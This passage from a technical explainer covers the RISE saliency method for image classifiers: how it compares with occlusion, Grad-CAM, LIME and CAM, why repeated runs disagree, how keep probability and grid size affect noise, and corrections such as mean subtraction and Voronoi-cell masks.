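| Mean score over all masks | 0.7 | 0.3 |
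| Banzhaf value of head or body | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Banzhaf value of lawn | 0 | 0 |
| Score lost by hiding the head alone | 0 | 0.8 |

Once the mean score is subtracted, the two RISE maps are identical, with 0.2 for each part of the dog and 0 for the lawn. Both maps highlight the dog, but neither shows whether the classifier needs one part or both. Before the subtraction, the maps differ only by a constant offset, which is invisible if the software stretches the colours from the lowest value in each map to the highest.

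Occlusion immediately distinguishes the two classifiers, so it's worth running both methods. If a region is bright in the RISE map but blank in the occlusion map, the classifier probably uses that region but can rely on another part of the photo when it is covered.

The difference $E_1 - E_0$ depends on the keep probability $p$. When one part is enough, the head matters only if the body is hidden, so the difference is $0.8(1-p)$. When both are needed, the head matters only if the body is visible, so the difference is $0.8p$. At $p = 0.8$ these are 0.16 and 0.64, and as $p$ approaches 1 they approach 0 and 0.8, the drops that occlusion measures. In principle, RISE could therefore imitate occlusion by hiding very little, but each cell would then be hidden in only a few masks, and the factor $1-p$ would make the contrast in the map very faint.

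### The settings in the paper and in software

Petsiuk and colleagues used the same grid and keep probability throughout, and empirically chose 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) notes that they don't explain these choices further.

The front page of Petsiuk and colleagues' code repository lists three notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its output, but it doesn't state the number of masks, the grid size or the keep probability. Other libraries have made their own choices:

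- The defaults in Facebook Research's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise* are the paper's settings for ResNet50.
- DEEL, the project behind the Xplique library, uses the paper's settings for VGG16.
- DIANNA's *Source code for rise_image*, which is based on one of the official notebooks, has a default of 1,000 masks and an 8 by 8 grid, and it tunes the keep probability automatically.
- XAITK's *RISEGrid* has no defaults for these settings, so the user has to choose all three.

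Two people who both "ran RISE" may therefore have used very different amounts of computation. All else being equal, a map from 1,000 masks has almost three times as much random error as one from 8,000. The grid's resolution also affects the map, but finer grids aren't always better. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) reports more precise maps from finer grids when a photo contains several objects, while *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) finds no systematic improvement in deletion scores on industrial images.

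### Deletion and insertion results

In their main experiment, Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with occlusion, Grad-CAM and LIME on the ImageNet validation photos, explaining the most probable class for each photo. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides the image into superpixels, which are irregular patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It hides random sets of patches and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's score based on which patches are visible. Each patch's weight in that model is its importance.

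| Method | Evaluations per map | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1, plus a backward pass | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion | 441 | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 8,000 or 4,000 | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

Lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion, so RISE came first in all four columns and occlusion came last. The RISE figures are averages over three runs. For ResNet50, the standard deviation between runs was 0.0006 or less, so the random choice of masks can't explain RISE's lead. The closest result was deletion on VGG16, where RISE beat LIME by 0.0034 and the standard deviation between RISE runs was 0.0025.

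RISE used more computation than the methods it was compared with. On ResNet50, it used about 18 times as many evaluations as occlusion and 8 times as many as LIME. On VGG16, it used about 9 and 4 times as many. Occlusion was also run with only one window size, 64 pixels. With 6,891 evaluations, it could have combined windows of 16, 32 and 64 pixels, all with a stride of 4. That might not have beaten RISE, but we can't separate the benefit of random masks from the benefit of more computation in this experiment.

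The comparison with LIME has a similar problem. Covert and colleagues cite a result from game theory that if a linear model is fitted with equal weight on every combination of regions and no penalty for complexity, its coefficients are the Banzhaf values. Fitted this way, with the same regions and enough samples, LIME would rank the regions exactly as RISE does at $p = 0.5$. In practice, LIME gives more weight to masked copies that resemble the original and uses superpixels instead of a shifting grid. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute LIME's weaker maps to the superpixels. They may be right, but the two methods also used different numbers of samples.

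The deletion test may also favour RISE slightly, because it sets the removed pixels to zero, which is also how RISE hides them. RISE's scores are therefore based on how the classifier responds to zeroed pixels, whereas Grad-CAM's map is computed from the unmasked image alone.

Insertion scores are better on ResNet50, but every method has a better deletion score on VGG16. The deletion results contradict Petsiuk and colleagues' statement that the scores are better for ResNet50, which they find intuitive because it is the better classifier. A likely reason for the split is that both scores are areas under a curve of the classifier's confidence. A network that is more confident throughout gets a larger area in both tests, which is better for insertion but worse for deletion. The scores are therefore useful for comparing maps of the same network but of little use for judging which network is easier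 to explain.

### Where CAM wins

For the pointing game, Petsiuk and colleagues used two collections of photos with annotated objects, PASCAL VOC07 and MS COCO 2014. The figures for the other methods come from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. Those methods are all white-box, so the pointing game results don't compare RISE with occlusion or LIME.

| Method | VGG16, VOC | VGG16, COCO | ResNet50, VOC | ResNet50, COCO |
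|---|---|---|---|---|
| c-MWP | 80.0% | 49.6% | 89.2% | 57.4% |
| CAM | – | – | 90.6% | 58.4% |
| RISE | 87.3% | 50.7% | 88.9% | 55.6% |

CAM (class activation mapping), the predecessor of Grad-CAM, works only for networks that average their last feature maps just before the classification layer, so it can't be used on VGG16. c-MWP is the stronger of two versions of Excitation Backprop, which traces a class score back through the network's neurons. Three other white-box methods scored lower than RISE on both networks and both collections.

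On VOC with VGG16, RISE beat the next-best method by more than seven points. On ResNet50 it came third on both collections, behind CAM and c-MWP. It trailed c-MWP on VOC by 0.3 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.6 between RISE runs, but trailed CAM by 1.7 points on VOC and 2.8 on COCO. CAM therefore finds the annotated object slightly more often when a network has the structure CAM requires and its internals are available, and it needs one evaluation instead of 8,000.

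This doesn't prove that CAM's maps are more faithful. The ImageNet experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because it included Grad-CAM but not CAM.

### The black sheep and the carriage

The photo in which ResNet50 mistook a black sheep for a cow shows how people might use RISE to find a mistake. The map is good evidence of the mix-up, but much weaker evidence for the cause that Petsiuk and colleagues suggest, a shortage of black sheep in the training data. It shows where the evidence for "cow" is, but not which property of the animal the network responds to, which could be its colour, pose or head shape. Someone could test the colour by making the sheep white in an image editor and running the classifier again, but would have to check the training data separately.

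RISE can explain other kinds of output as long as the model returns a number. Petsiuk and colleagues applied it to a captioning model, which writes a sentence one word at a time and gives every possible next word a probability. They used this probability as the score:

$$f(x, s, w_k) = P[w_k \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}],$$

where $s$ is the sentence so far and $w_k$ is the next word. For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", they made one map for "horse", given the word "A", and another for "carriage", given "A horse and". They also made a map for "white" as the first word, which isn't in the caption at all. The sentence so far stays fixed while the image changes, so the map shows which parts of the photo support the next word. This is a demonstration on a single photo, and the paper doesn't measure how accurate the maps are.

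### Noisy maps

The paper's appendix includes a few failures, in which RISE found the important features but left bright patches scattered over the background. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute the patches partly to using only a sample of the possible masks, and say they appear especially when a photo contains objects of different sizes.

An object's size can be a problem. Suppose an object covers ten cells and the classifier needs all of them. A random grid shows all ten with probability 1/1,024, so about eight of 8,000 masked copies would get a high score. If any one of the ten cells is enough, only about eight copies would hide the object completely and get a low score. In both cases, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 as before, each cell's Banzhaf value is $0.8/512$, or about 0.0016, and random error can easily be larger than that. Most real classifiers' scores probably fall more gradually as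 parts disappear, which makes the signal stronger. But a grid that works well for a dog's face may be too fine for a bus and too coarse for a distant bird.

Using more masks reduces the random error, but halving the error takes four times as many masks. Even 32,768 masks are not always enough. In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, three runs with that many masks produced different maps for the same photo.

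## When repeated RISE runs disagree

RISE draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same photo with the same settings produce somewhat different maps. Occlusion doesn't have this problem, because the square visits the same positions every time. Lukas Brunke, Prateek Agrawal and Nikhil George of Volkswagen measured the differences in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*. They point out that carmakers have to validate suppliers' models without seeing the weights, which is the situation RISE was designed for. But a map that changes between runs is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a model.

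### Three runs for each photo

To explain ResNet50's most probable class for ImageNet photos, Brunke and colleagues ran RISE three times on each photo. They used the original paper's 7 by 7 grid and keep probability of 0.5, but about four times as many masks. Each run had its own 32,768 masks, so each photo took 98,304 evaluations.

To compare two maps, they used the L2 distance, which is normally the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels:

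$$d(S_i, S_j) = \sqrt{\sum_\lambda \big(S_i(\lambda) - S_j(\lambda)\big)^2}.$$

A photo counted as converged if the final maps from its three runs were less than 2,000 apart. The final maps for a photo of a bull mastiff were nearly indistinguishable, but at 8,000 masks, the original paper's setting, at least one pair was still more than 2,000 apart. In a random sample of 1,000 photos, only 389 converged.

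The finding that most photos don't converge partly reflects the choice of threshold. Brunke and colleagues chose 2,000 because it was the peak of a histogram of the distances for 1,000 photos, and then checked by eye that it gave good results. A threshold at the most common distance is likely to leave many photos on each side, and if the histogram has a long tail of large distances, more than half of the photos will fail. With a looser threshold, more photos would have counted as converged.

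The paper doesn't give the scale of the maps, so the meaning of a distance of 2,000 is also unclear. Two maps of 224 by 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1 can't be more than 224 apart, so the threshold must refer to some other scale or to a squared distance. Readers need to know which before they can apply it to their own maps.

Errors on individual photos largely cancel out when scores are averaged over a whole dataset, so a stable average doesn't show that RISE is stable on each photo. Petsiuk and colleagues relied on such averages when they took the low standard deviations between their three runs as a sign that RISE is robust to the randomness of its masks. For ResNet50, the average deletion score over ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos had a standard deviation of 0.0005 between runs. If each photo had its own masks, that would be compatible with a standard deviation of about 0.11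 for a single photo, which is as large as the average score.

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found a similar pattern with LIME. On 1,735 ImageNet photos, changing only the random seed often changed the map. They warn that papers usually report accuracy scores averaged over a dataset, which don't show this variation.

### The goldfish photo

One of the photos that failed shows several goldfish, and the distances between its three maps never came close to the threshold. When Brunke and colleagues lowered the keep probability to 0.1, the maps converged, but only as the number of masks approached 32,768.

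They then tried 20 settings, combining keep probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with grids of 5, 7, 9 and 11 cells per side. They ran each setting three times, for a total of almost two million evaluations if every run used the full number of masks. No setting with a keep probability of 0.5 or more converged on the goldfish photo. The settings that converged gave different maps from one another.

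The grid size had no consistent effect on the noise. Brunke and colleagues tried grids of 3, 4, 5 and 7 cells per side on one photo of Yorkshire terriers and one of pugs. In both photos, finer grids produced more distinct peaks on the individual dogs. But as the grids got finer, the average distance between runs rose for the terriers and fell for the pugs.

Brunke and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the goldfish result. The visible half of the photo almost always includes at least one fish, so nearly every masked copy gets a high score. They don't test this further, but a short calculation supports it.

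### Why no single keep probability suits every photo

Suppose $k$ cells of the grid each contain a goldfish, and the classifier gives "goldfish" a score of 0.9 if at least one is visible and 0.1 if none is. The figures below are calculated for this idealised classifier, not measured on ResNet50.

As with the dog's head and body, one fish matters only if the other $k-1$ are hidden. Showing it instead of hiding it therefore raises the expected score by

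$$0.8\,(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

If the classifier instead needs all $k$ parts of one object, the increase is

$$0.8\,p^{k-1}.$$

The two formulas show a tradeoff in choosing the keep probability. A low one isolates one fish at a time but almost never shows all the parts of an object together, and a high one does the reverse.

The identity for the constant offset implies that the gap between an object cell and a background cell in a RISE map is $1-p$ times these amounts. With five goldfish and $p = 0.5$, the gap is $0.8/32 = 0.025$. Only about 250 of 8,000 masked copies hide every fish, and all the information about the fish comes from the contrast between those 250 and the rest. At $p = 0.1$, 59% of the copies hide every fish and the gap is 0.47.

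### How much of the map is noise

Whether anyone can see a gap of 0.025 depends on how much the values vary by chance. RISE's estimate for a cell is the average of $N$ terms, $f(x \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)/p$, one for each mask. Let $S$ be the exact RISE value of the cell, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the scores among the masks that show it. For a mask with values of 0 and 1, the variance of a single term is

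$$\frac{\sigma^2 + S^2}{p} - S^2 = \frac{\sigma^2 + (1-p)\,S^2}{p}.$$

The masks are independent, so the variance of the average is this amount divided by $N$. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 + (1-p)\,S^2}{pN}}.$$

It falls with $1/\sqrt{N}$, and it has two sources.

The term with $\sigma^2$ comes from real changes in the score as other parts of the photo appear and disappear. The term with $S^2$ comes from dividing by the expected number of times a cell is visible, $pN$, when the actual number is slightly different. If a classifier returns 0.9 for every image, its map should be uniform. With 8,000 masks at $p = 0.5$, the values instead vary from cell to cell with a standard deviation of 0.010, because some cells happen to be visible more often than others.

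For the goldfish, the relevant noise is in the difference between a fish cell and a background cell. At $p = 0.5$, half of the masks treat the two cells alike and contribute nothing to the difference. A quarter show the fish and hide the background cell, and all of these score 0.9. The remaining quarter do the opposite. Of these, 15 in 16 still score 0.9 thanks to another fish, and 1 in 16 scores 0.1. The variance of a single term is therefore

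$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.81 + 0.25 \times 0.76}{0.5^2} - 0.025^2 \approx 1.57.$$

Dividing the variance by 8,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.014, so the gap is only 1.8 standard errors. If the other 44 cells are all background, one or two of them will typically outrank any given fish cell. Even with 32,768 masks, the gap would be only 3.6 standard errors.

The table gives the results for five cells and 8,000 masks.

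| Keep probability | One of five is enough: gap | Gap in standard errors | All five needed: gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 14 | 0.00007 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 1.8 | 0.025 | 8.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.000008 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 20 |

A keep probability of 0.1 would fix the goldfish map but ruin the map of an object whose five parts are all needed. All five would be visible in one mask out of 100,000 on average, so a run of 8,000 would probably include none. The usual setting of 0.5 is a reasonable compromise if nothing is known about the image, although it evidently works much better for one of these kinds of image than for the other.

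For the goldfish, the noise is larger at $p = 0.1$ than at $p = 0.5$ (0.035 against 0.014), but the gap grows far more. If ResNet50 behaved like the idealised classifier, raw maps from different runs would be further apart at $p = 0.1$. The real maps converged, which suggests that Brunke and colleagues rescaled them before measuring the distance, or that ResNet50's scores were much lower with a tenth of the photo visible.

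### How common such photos are

This problem can arise whenever separate parts of an image can each support the classification, not only when a photo shows several goldfish. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, looked for such parts in the 50,000 ImageNet validation photos. They divided each photo into a 7 by 7 grid, the same size as RISE's, and searched for the smallest sets of cells that alone kept VGG's confidence at 90% or more of its original value. For about 80% of the photos, ten cells or fewer were enough.

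Their most thorough search found two or more sets with no cells in common in about 18% of photos. Allowing two sets to share one cell raised the figure to at least 31%. These shares are uncertain. Another table in the paper gives an average of 1.87 non-overlapping sets per photo, which is hard to reconcile with 79% of photos having only one. The searches started from an existing attribution map and didn't try every combination, so they may have missed some sets.

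Shitole and colleagues describe the decisions they found as "disjunctions of conjunctions". Any one of several regions is enough, but only if all of its cells are visible. A real photo can therefore combine the two cases in the table, and a keep probability that separates the regions well may be bad for showing any of them whole.

One proposal is to draw a graph instead of a single map. The graph starts from several regions that are each sufficient for the classification and shows how the classifier's confidence falls as cells are removed from each one. In a study, 100 participants had to choose which of two partly covered photos the classifier would score higher. They were correct significantly more often with the graphs than with ordinary attribution maps. This is some evidence that a single map leaves out information that matters to its readers.

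For users who still want one map, DIANNA chooses the keep probability separately for each image. It tries nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, with 100 masks each, and uses the one that makes the scores vary most. This makes sense because if every masked copy gets the same score, you can't tell which parts of the image matter. With five goldfish, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.14 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.39 at $p = 0.1$, so the rule would probably choose 0.1 or 0.2. If the classifier needed all five parts, the rule would probably choose 0.8 or 0.9.

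The search takes 900 evaluations, nearly as many as DIANNA's default of 1,000 for the map itself. It also uses the class with the largest spread, which may not be the class the user wants to explain. In a photo of goldfish in front of a castle ornament, the scores for "castle" could determine the keep probability for the goldfish map.

### Less noise from the same evaluations

Much of the noise in the goldfish map comes from the $S^2$ term, which is avoidable. One remedy is to subtract the mean score $\bar f$ from every score before weighting the masks:

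$$\frac{1}{pN} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(f(x \odot M_i) - \bar f\,\big)\, M_i(\lambda).$$

If we treat the mean score $\mathbb{E}[f]$ as known, subtracting it from each masked image's score replaces $S^2$ in the standard error with $(S - \mathbb{E}[f])^2$, which is usually much smaller. A classifier that always returns 0.9 then gets a map that is exactly zero everywhere.

The alternative is to divide by the number of times the cell was actually visible, or by the sum of its mask values if the masks have soft edges:

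$$\frac{\sum_i f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)}{\sum_i M_i(\lambda)}.$$

For large $N$, this removes the $S^2$ term and leaves a standard error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{pN}$. In the earlier example with four masks, it gives both the head and the body their exact value of 0.9.

Both remedies reuse scores that RISE has already computed, so they need no further evaluations. For five interchangeable goldfish and 8,000 masks, the gap between fish and background becomes:

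| Estimate | Gap in standard errors, $p = 0.5$ | Gap in standard errors, $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original RISE formula | 1.8 | 14 |
| Mean subtracted from each score | 11 | 24 |
| Divided by the actual count | 11 | 34 |

At $p = 0.5$, subtracting the mean reduces the noise as much as using 41 times as many masks would. The benefit is smaller when the scores are already low. If all five parts are needed, the figure at $p = 0.5$ rises only from 8.5 to 11.

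The order of the steps is important. Subtracting the mean score from a finished map removes the offset but leaves the noise between cells unchanged. This is also true of the correction in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, which estimates the mean score with a pixel visible minus the mean score with it hidden. The formula is the same as for RISE, except that $M_i(\lambda)/p$ becomes

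$$\frac{M_i(\lambda) - p}{p(1-p)}.$$

This subtracts $p$ from the masks but nothing from the scores. The difference between any two pixels' values is the original RISE difference divided by $1-p$, and the noise grows by the same factor. The paper proves that an irrelevant pixel has a value of zero on average, but in a finite sample it can still rank above a pixel that shows a goldfish.

*REPEAT* (2024) gives a bound on the number of masks needed for a given accuracy in RELAX, a masking method that explains a network's internal representation of an image and normally uses 3,000 masks. The bound shrinks when the highest and lowest similarity scores are close together. A bound that depends only on this range can't hold for the original RISE formula, because even constant scores produce noise in it. Such a bound makes sense for RISE only after one of the two corrections.

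Brunke and colleagues' paper gives the original formula, with neither correction, so their 611 failures don't show how noisy a map from 32,768 evaluations has to be. Reweighting the same scores might well have made the maps for some of those photos converge.

### Splitting the masks in half

A user can check a RISE map without running anything twice:

1. Keep the score for each mask.
2. Divide the masks into two random halves and compute a map from each half.
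3. Calculate the correlation $r$ between the two maps, pixel by pixel.

The correlation $r$ will be near 0 if the maps agree only by chance and near 1 if they have the same pattern. Unlike a distance of 2,000, it doesn't depend on the scale of the maps.

The final map uses all the masks, so it is better than either half. Let $V$ be the variance of the exact map across pixels and $E$ the variance of the noise in one half. Then $r = V/(V+E)$. The full map has half as much noise variance, so two full maps from separate runs would have a correlation of

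$$\frac{V}{V + E/2} = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

If the halves correlate at 0.5, two complete runs should correlate at about 0.67. By the same reasoning, $r/(1-r)$ should grow in proportion to the number of masks, so we can estimate from a small run how many masks the final one needs.

*GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) provides some figures to try this on. The software explains forecasts from Aurora, a Microsoft weather model. The score is a forecast quantity, such as humidity at an altitude of about 1,500 metres over part of the Alps. Its version of RISE hides random parts of a global weather map using a grid of 18 by 36 cells, and subtracts the mean from both the scores and the masks.

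With 32 masks, maps from independent draws had an average correlation of about 0.06. With 1,024 masks, the average was 0.68, close to the 0.67 that the rule above predicts when starting from 0.06 and using 32 times as many masks. By the same rule, reaching 0.95 would take about 9,200 masks. This is a rough estimate, extrapolated from averages over a few test cases.

Koprolin and colleagues also report a "self-correlation" that rises from about 0.30 to 1.00 over the same range, but they don't define it in detail. It presumably compares the map at each stage with the final map from the same run, so it would end at 1.00 however noisy the final map is. Watching a map stabilize as masks accumulate is therefore misleading, and the only fair test is to compare maps made from separate sets of masks. Fixing the random seed doesn't make a map more reliable, because it reproduces the same errors every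 time.

The number of masks RISE needs to produce stable maps depends on the image and the model. For photos with a single object, *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* reports a consistency score between repeated RISE maps of 0.957 with 100 masks and 0.999 with 4,000. A fixed number of masks is therefore more than some photos need and too few for others.

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) shows how to estimate, from a small number of altered images, how many more are needed for a given certainty, such as a 95% interval narrower than 0.1. The user can then decide whether the explanation is worth the computation. The method applies to explanations that fit a local linear model, as LIME does. For RISE, two half-maps and the rule for $r/(1-r)$ give a rougher estimate of how many more masks are needed.

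A high correlation means that the number of masks was large enough for the chosen settings. The map may still be unfaithful to the classifier, because a bad choice of fill can produce the same misleading map every time. A low correlation can mean that the run used too few masks or that the exact map is almost flat, as it is for the goldfish at $p = 0.5$. Repeating the check with a different keep probability can help distinguish these two cases.

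### Should people stop using RISE?

Brunke and colleagues conclude that methods which mask the input are unreliable for understanding a network's predictions, and that the current ones "should not be used in practice". They base this partly on tests where changing only the fill changed the map. The conclusion is stronger than their evidence on random masks supports, because they tested only one network and one random method with its noisier formula, and chose a threshold that made many failures likely. Their convergence results also don't apply to occlusion, which has no random masks.

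Their objection about settings is harder to answer. Different combinations of grid size and keep probability can converge on different maps of the same photo, and there is no general rule for choosing between them. More masks won't resolve this, because each map correctly measures something slightly different. At $p = 0.1$, the map shows which cells raise the score when almost everything else is hidden, and at $p = 0.9$ it shows which cells' removal lowers the score when almost everything else is visible. Someone using RISE to approve a supplier's model should therefore fix the settings in advance, or require the conclusion to hold at several keep probabilities.

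Brunke and colleagues are right to object to a single run with default settings and no check. Such a run may be good enough to suggest a hypothesis, which the user can test by covering the relevant region, but it isn't enough to show that the classifier ignores a region that looks dark in the map.

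## How large the masked pieces should be

The grid size $h$ determines how large RISE's hidden pieces are, and there are problems at both ends of the range. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, found that a coarse grid usually gives a stable map after about 300 masks, but the map is imprecise. Grids with more than 12 cells per side can show finer detail, but their maps stay noisy unless the run uses more than 10,000 masks. (The work is a master's thesis, also published as *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods*.)

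### The price of a finer grid

Dividing a 224-pixel image into 7, 14 or 28 cells per side makes each cell about 32, 16 or 8 pixels wide. RISE has to estimate one value per cell from its masks, which is 49, 196 or 784 values.

To see how many masks this takes, suppose each visible part of an object adds to the score independently of the others. An object of 64 by 128 pixels fills eight cells of the 7 by 7 grid. If the score rises evenly from 0.1 with the object hidden to 0.9 with all of it visible, each cell adds 0.1. Halving the side of the cells splits each one into four smaller cells that add 0.025 each.

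In the original RISE formula, most of the random error comes from some cells happening to be visible more often than others, and this doesn't shrink with the cells. If the object's total effect $A$ is spread over $k$ cells, then

$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{SE}} \propto \frac{A}{k}\sqrt{N},$$

where the gap is the difference in the map between an object cell and a background cell. Keeping this ratio constant requires $N$ to grow with $k^2$. Halving the cell side multiplies $k$ by 4, so it takes about 16 times as many masks. A run that needs 8,000 masks at $h=7$ would need about 128,000 at $h=14$ and two million at $h=28$.

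Subtracting the mean score before weighting the masks greatly reduces the number of masks needed for finer grids. The remaining noise comes from variation in the score, which shrinks with the cells because each mask then shows a more typical share of the object. In this additive example, $N$ needs to grow only in proportion to $k$, or about four times for each halving of the cell width. The table gives the results for 8,000 masks and $p = 0.5$, ignoring soft edges and random shifts.

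| Grid size $h$ | Cell side | Unknowns | Effect of one object cell | Gap in standard errors, original formula | Gap in standard errors, mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32 pixels | 49 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 23 |
| 14 | 16 pixels | 196 | 0.025 | 1.6 | 11 |
| 28 | 8 pixels | 784 | 0.00625 | 0.4 | 5.6 |

With the mean subtracted, the finest grid does nearly as well as the coarsest grid does with the original formula. Anyone who wants more detail should therefore subtract the mean before adding more masks.

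### Masks that all look alike

Real classifiers aren't additive, which can make fine grids worse than they appear in the table. At $p = 0.5$, masks show half of the object on average, but the visible share varies much less from mask to mask when the pieces are small. Its standard deviation is 18 percentage points when the object covers eight cells and 4 points when it covers 128.

Suppose the classifier gives a score of 0.9 whenever at least 40% of the object is visible, and 0.1 otherwise. With the coarse grid, less than 40% of the object is visible in about 36% of masks, which gives plenty of low scores to learn from. With the finest grid, that happens in only about 1% of masks, so the object stays recognisable in almost every masked copy and the scores give very little information about where it is.

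A classifier that needs to see 70% of the object has the opposite problem, because the coarse grid shows enough of it in 14% of masks but the finest grid does so in only a few per million. A fine grid therefore works well only if the score changes noticeably when about half of the object is visible. A different keep probability can help, but the right one depends on the image.

Classifiers can also use parts of the photo that the mask only dims. Sakowicz darkened 50 ImageNet photos evenly and found that 40% of the original brightness was enough to restore the rank of the labelled class in 90% of them. The soft edges of a RISE mask leave many pixels at around that brightness, so the classifier can use a larger share of the photo than the keep probability. He expects that hiding single pixels at random, with $p$ near 0.5, would leave the whole image usable even without soft edges.

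### Why a smooth map is not a sharp one

RISE shifts its masks randomly and enlarges them with bilinear interpolation, so maps from a 7 by 7 grid have smooth contours and peaks that can lie anywhere in the photo. These steps hide the 49 cells but don't add resolution.

Suppose only one tiny spot in the photo matters, and the score depends linearly on how bright the mask leaves it. With 32-pixel cells, no shifts and hard edges, the map shows the whole cell containing the spot as a uniform bright square, because every mask hides or shows all the pixels in that cell together.

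Random shifts break up some of these pairs. If all shifts within a cell are equally likely, a pixel 8 pixels to the right of the spot shares a cell with it in 75% of masks. Once the constant offset is removed, that pixel gets 75% of the spot's value. Pixels farther to the right get steadily less, falling to zero 32 pixels from the spot.

Bilinear enlargement then spreads the effect further, because it blends neighbouring cells. A pixel 8 pixels from the spot gets 92% of the spot's value, one 16 pixels away gets 72%, and one 32 pixels away gets 25%. The single spot becomes a smooth hill about 46 pixels wide at half its height, wider than the original square.

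Two important spots can merge into a single peak on the map. If they are 32 pixels apart, equally important, and their effects on the classifier's score add up, the map is highest halfway between them, even though the pixels there don't affect the score. For a face with its eyes that far apart, the map would peak on the bridge of the nose. Using more masks would make this peak more stable but wouldn't move it.

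The shifts are still worth having. When Sakowicz made RISE maps without them, the grid lines were visible even with soft edges. A reader could easily mistake such a line for the boundary of an object.

### Cutting a goldfish in half

The position of the cells can also change which object appears most important. Sakowicz calls this feature slicing and demonstrates it on a photo of several goldfish. He drew 11 irregular cells by hand so that each fish had its own cell, and ran 1,000 masks with a keep probability of 0.125. The more confidently the classifier recognised a fish, the higher that fish scored in the resulting map.

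He then added a cell whose edge cut through the highest-ranked fish. That fish's value fell, because many masks now showed only part of it, and another fish took first place. When he cut the second fish too, the highest value moved back to a piece of the first. The classifier and the photo stayed the same throughout. With both fish cut, the map seemed to have no important features when drawn on a common colour scale.

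RISE's random shifts reduce this effect by cutting the fish in different places, but they can't remove it if the cells are much smaller than a fish, because every mask then cuts every fish.

The second artefact that Sakowicz describes is misattribution, in which an irrelevant region gets credit for appearing alongside a relevant one. His example has three cells, containing a dog, a cat and neutral background. As he raised the keep probability towards 0.9, the background cell's value for "dog" approached the dog cell's value. The cat cell stayed darker, because showing a cat lowers the softmax probability of "dog".

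Adding masks reduces only the misattribution that is due to chance, although Sakowicz writes that misattribution diminishes as the number of masks grows. If the dog alone raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, the exact RISE value of a neutral cell is $0.1 + 0.8p$, which is 0.18 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.82 at $p = 0.9$. The dog's value is 0.9 at both settings. Even an unlimited number of masks would leave these values unchanged, because this is another form of the constant offset.

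A high keep probability can make an important region look unimportant. In Sakowicz's maps for a bull mastiff, the eyes and snout were dark when most of the photo was visible. Those features also support "pug" and "Shih-Tzu", so showing them moved some probability to other breeds. The dark area disappeared at low keep probabilities, which suggests that the classifier needs the face to recognise the dog but relies on other features to identify its breed.

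### Irregular cells

To make the maps less coarse, Sakowicz changes the shape of the cells. His method, VRISE, scatters random points over the image and assigns every pixel to the nearest point. This produces a Voronoi mesh, made of polygons of varying sizes. VRISE then hides a random selection of polygons, softens the edges with a Gaussian blur, and averages the masks as RISE does.

A single mesh would cut the image in the same places every time, so VRISE draws many meshes and takes a few masks from each. Using many meshes replaces the random shifts in RISE. Matching the quality of RISE maps took about 100 meshes, and using more brought almost no further improvement.

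He also changed which masks may be drawn. A mask that hides everything or shows everything contains no information about location, and with $d$ independent cells the chance of drawing one is

$$p^d + (1-p)^d.$$

A random mask is useless if it hides every cell of the grid or none of them. For a 3 by 3 grid with $p = 0.1$, the chance of this is 39%. Sakowicz's generator draws masks in the usual way and replaces the useless ones. With a 4 by 4 grid and $p = 0.125$, where about 12% of masks are useless, the maps converged 2.5% faster on average. At RISE's usual settings, the chance of a useless mask is about one in 280 trillion, so the replacement makes no difference.

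### Squares against polygons

Sakowicz tested the effect of cell shape on 200 ImageNet photos using ResNet50, with 4,000 masks per map. He compared squares and polygons at four densities, matched the blur as closely as he could, and applied the rule against useless masks to both methods. These are the results for $p = 0.5$, with squares first and polygons second in each column:

| Cells | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game |
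|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.126 / 0.109 | 0.628 / 0.640 | 71% / 76% |
| 25 | 0.110 / 0.101 | 0.643 / 0.653 | 79% / 81% |
| 49 | 0.099 / 0.096 | 0.658 / 0.662 | 85% / 81% |
| 81 | 0.093 / 0.090 | 0.661 / 0.667 | 86% / 84% |

Polygons helped most when the cells were large. Switching from 16 squares to 16 polygons improved the deletion score about as much as switching to 25 squares, but the finer grid is simpler and needs no extra evaluations. At 49 cells, RISE's usual density, polygons gave only a small gain and worsened results on the pointing game.

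Smaller squares also brought diminishing returns. Going from 49 to 81 squares raised the insertion score by less than 0.004, and at $p = 0.25$ lowered it slightly. We would expect this if noise was starting to offset the benefit of the extra detail, but the experiment doesn't separate noise from the other effects of small squares.

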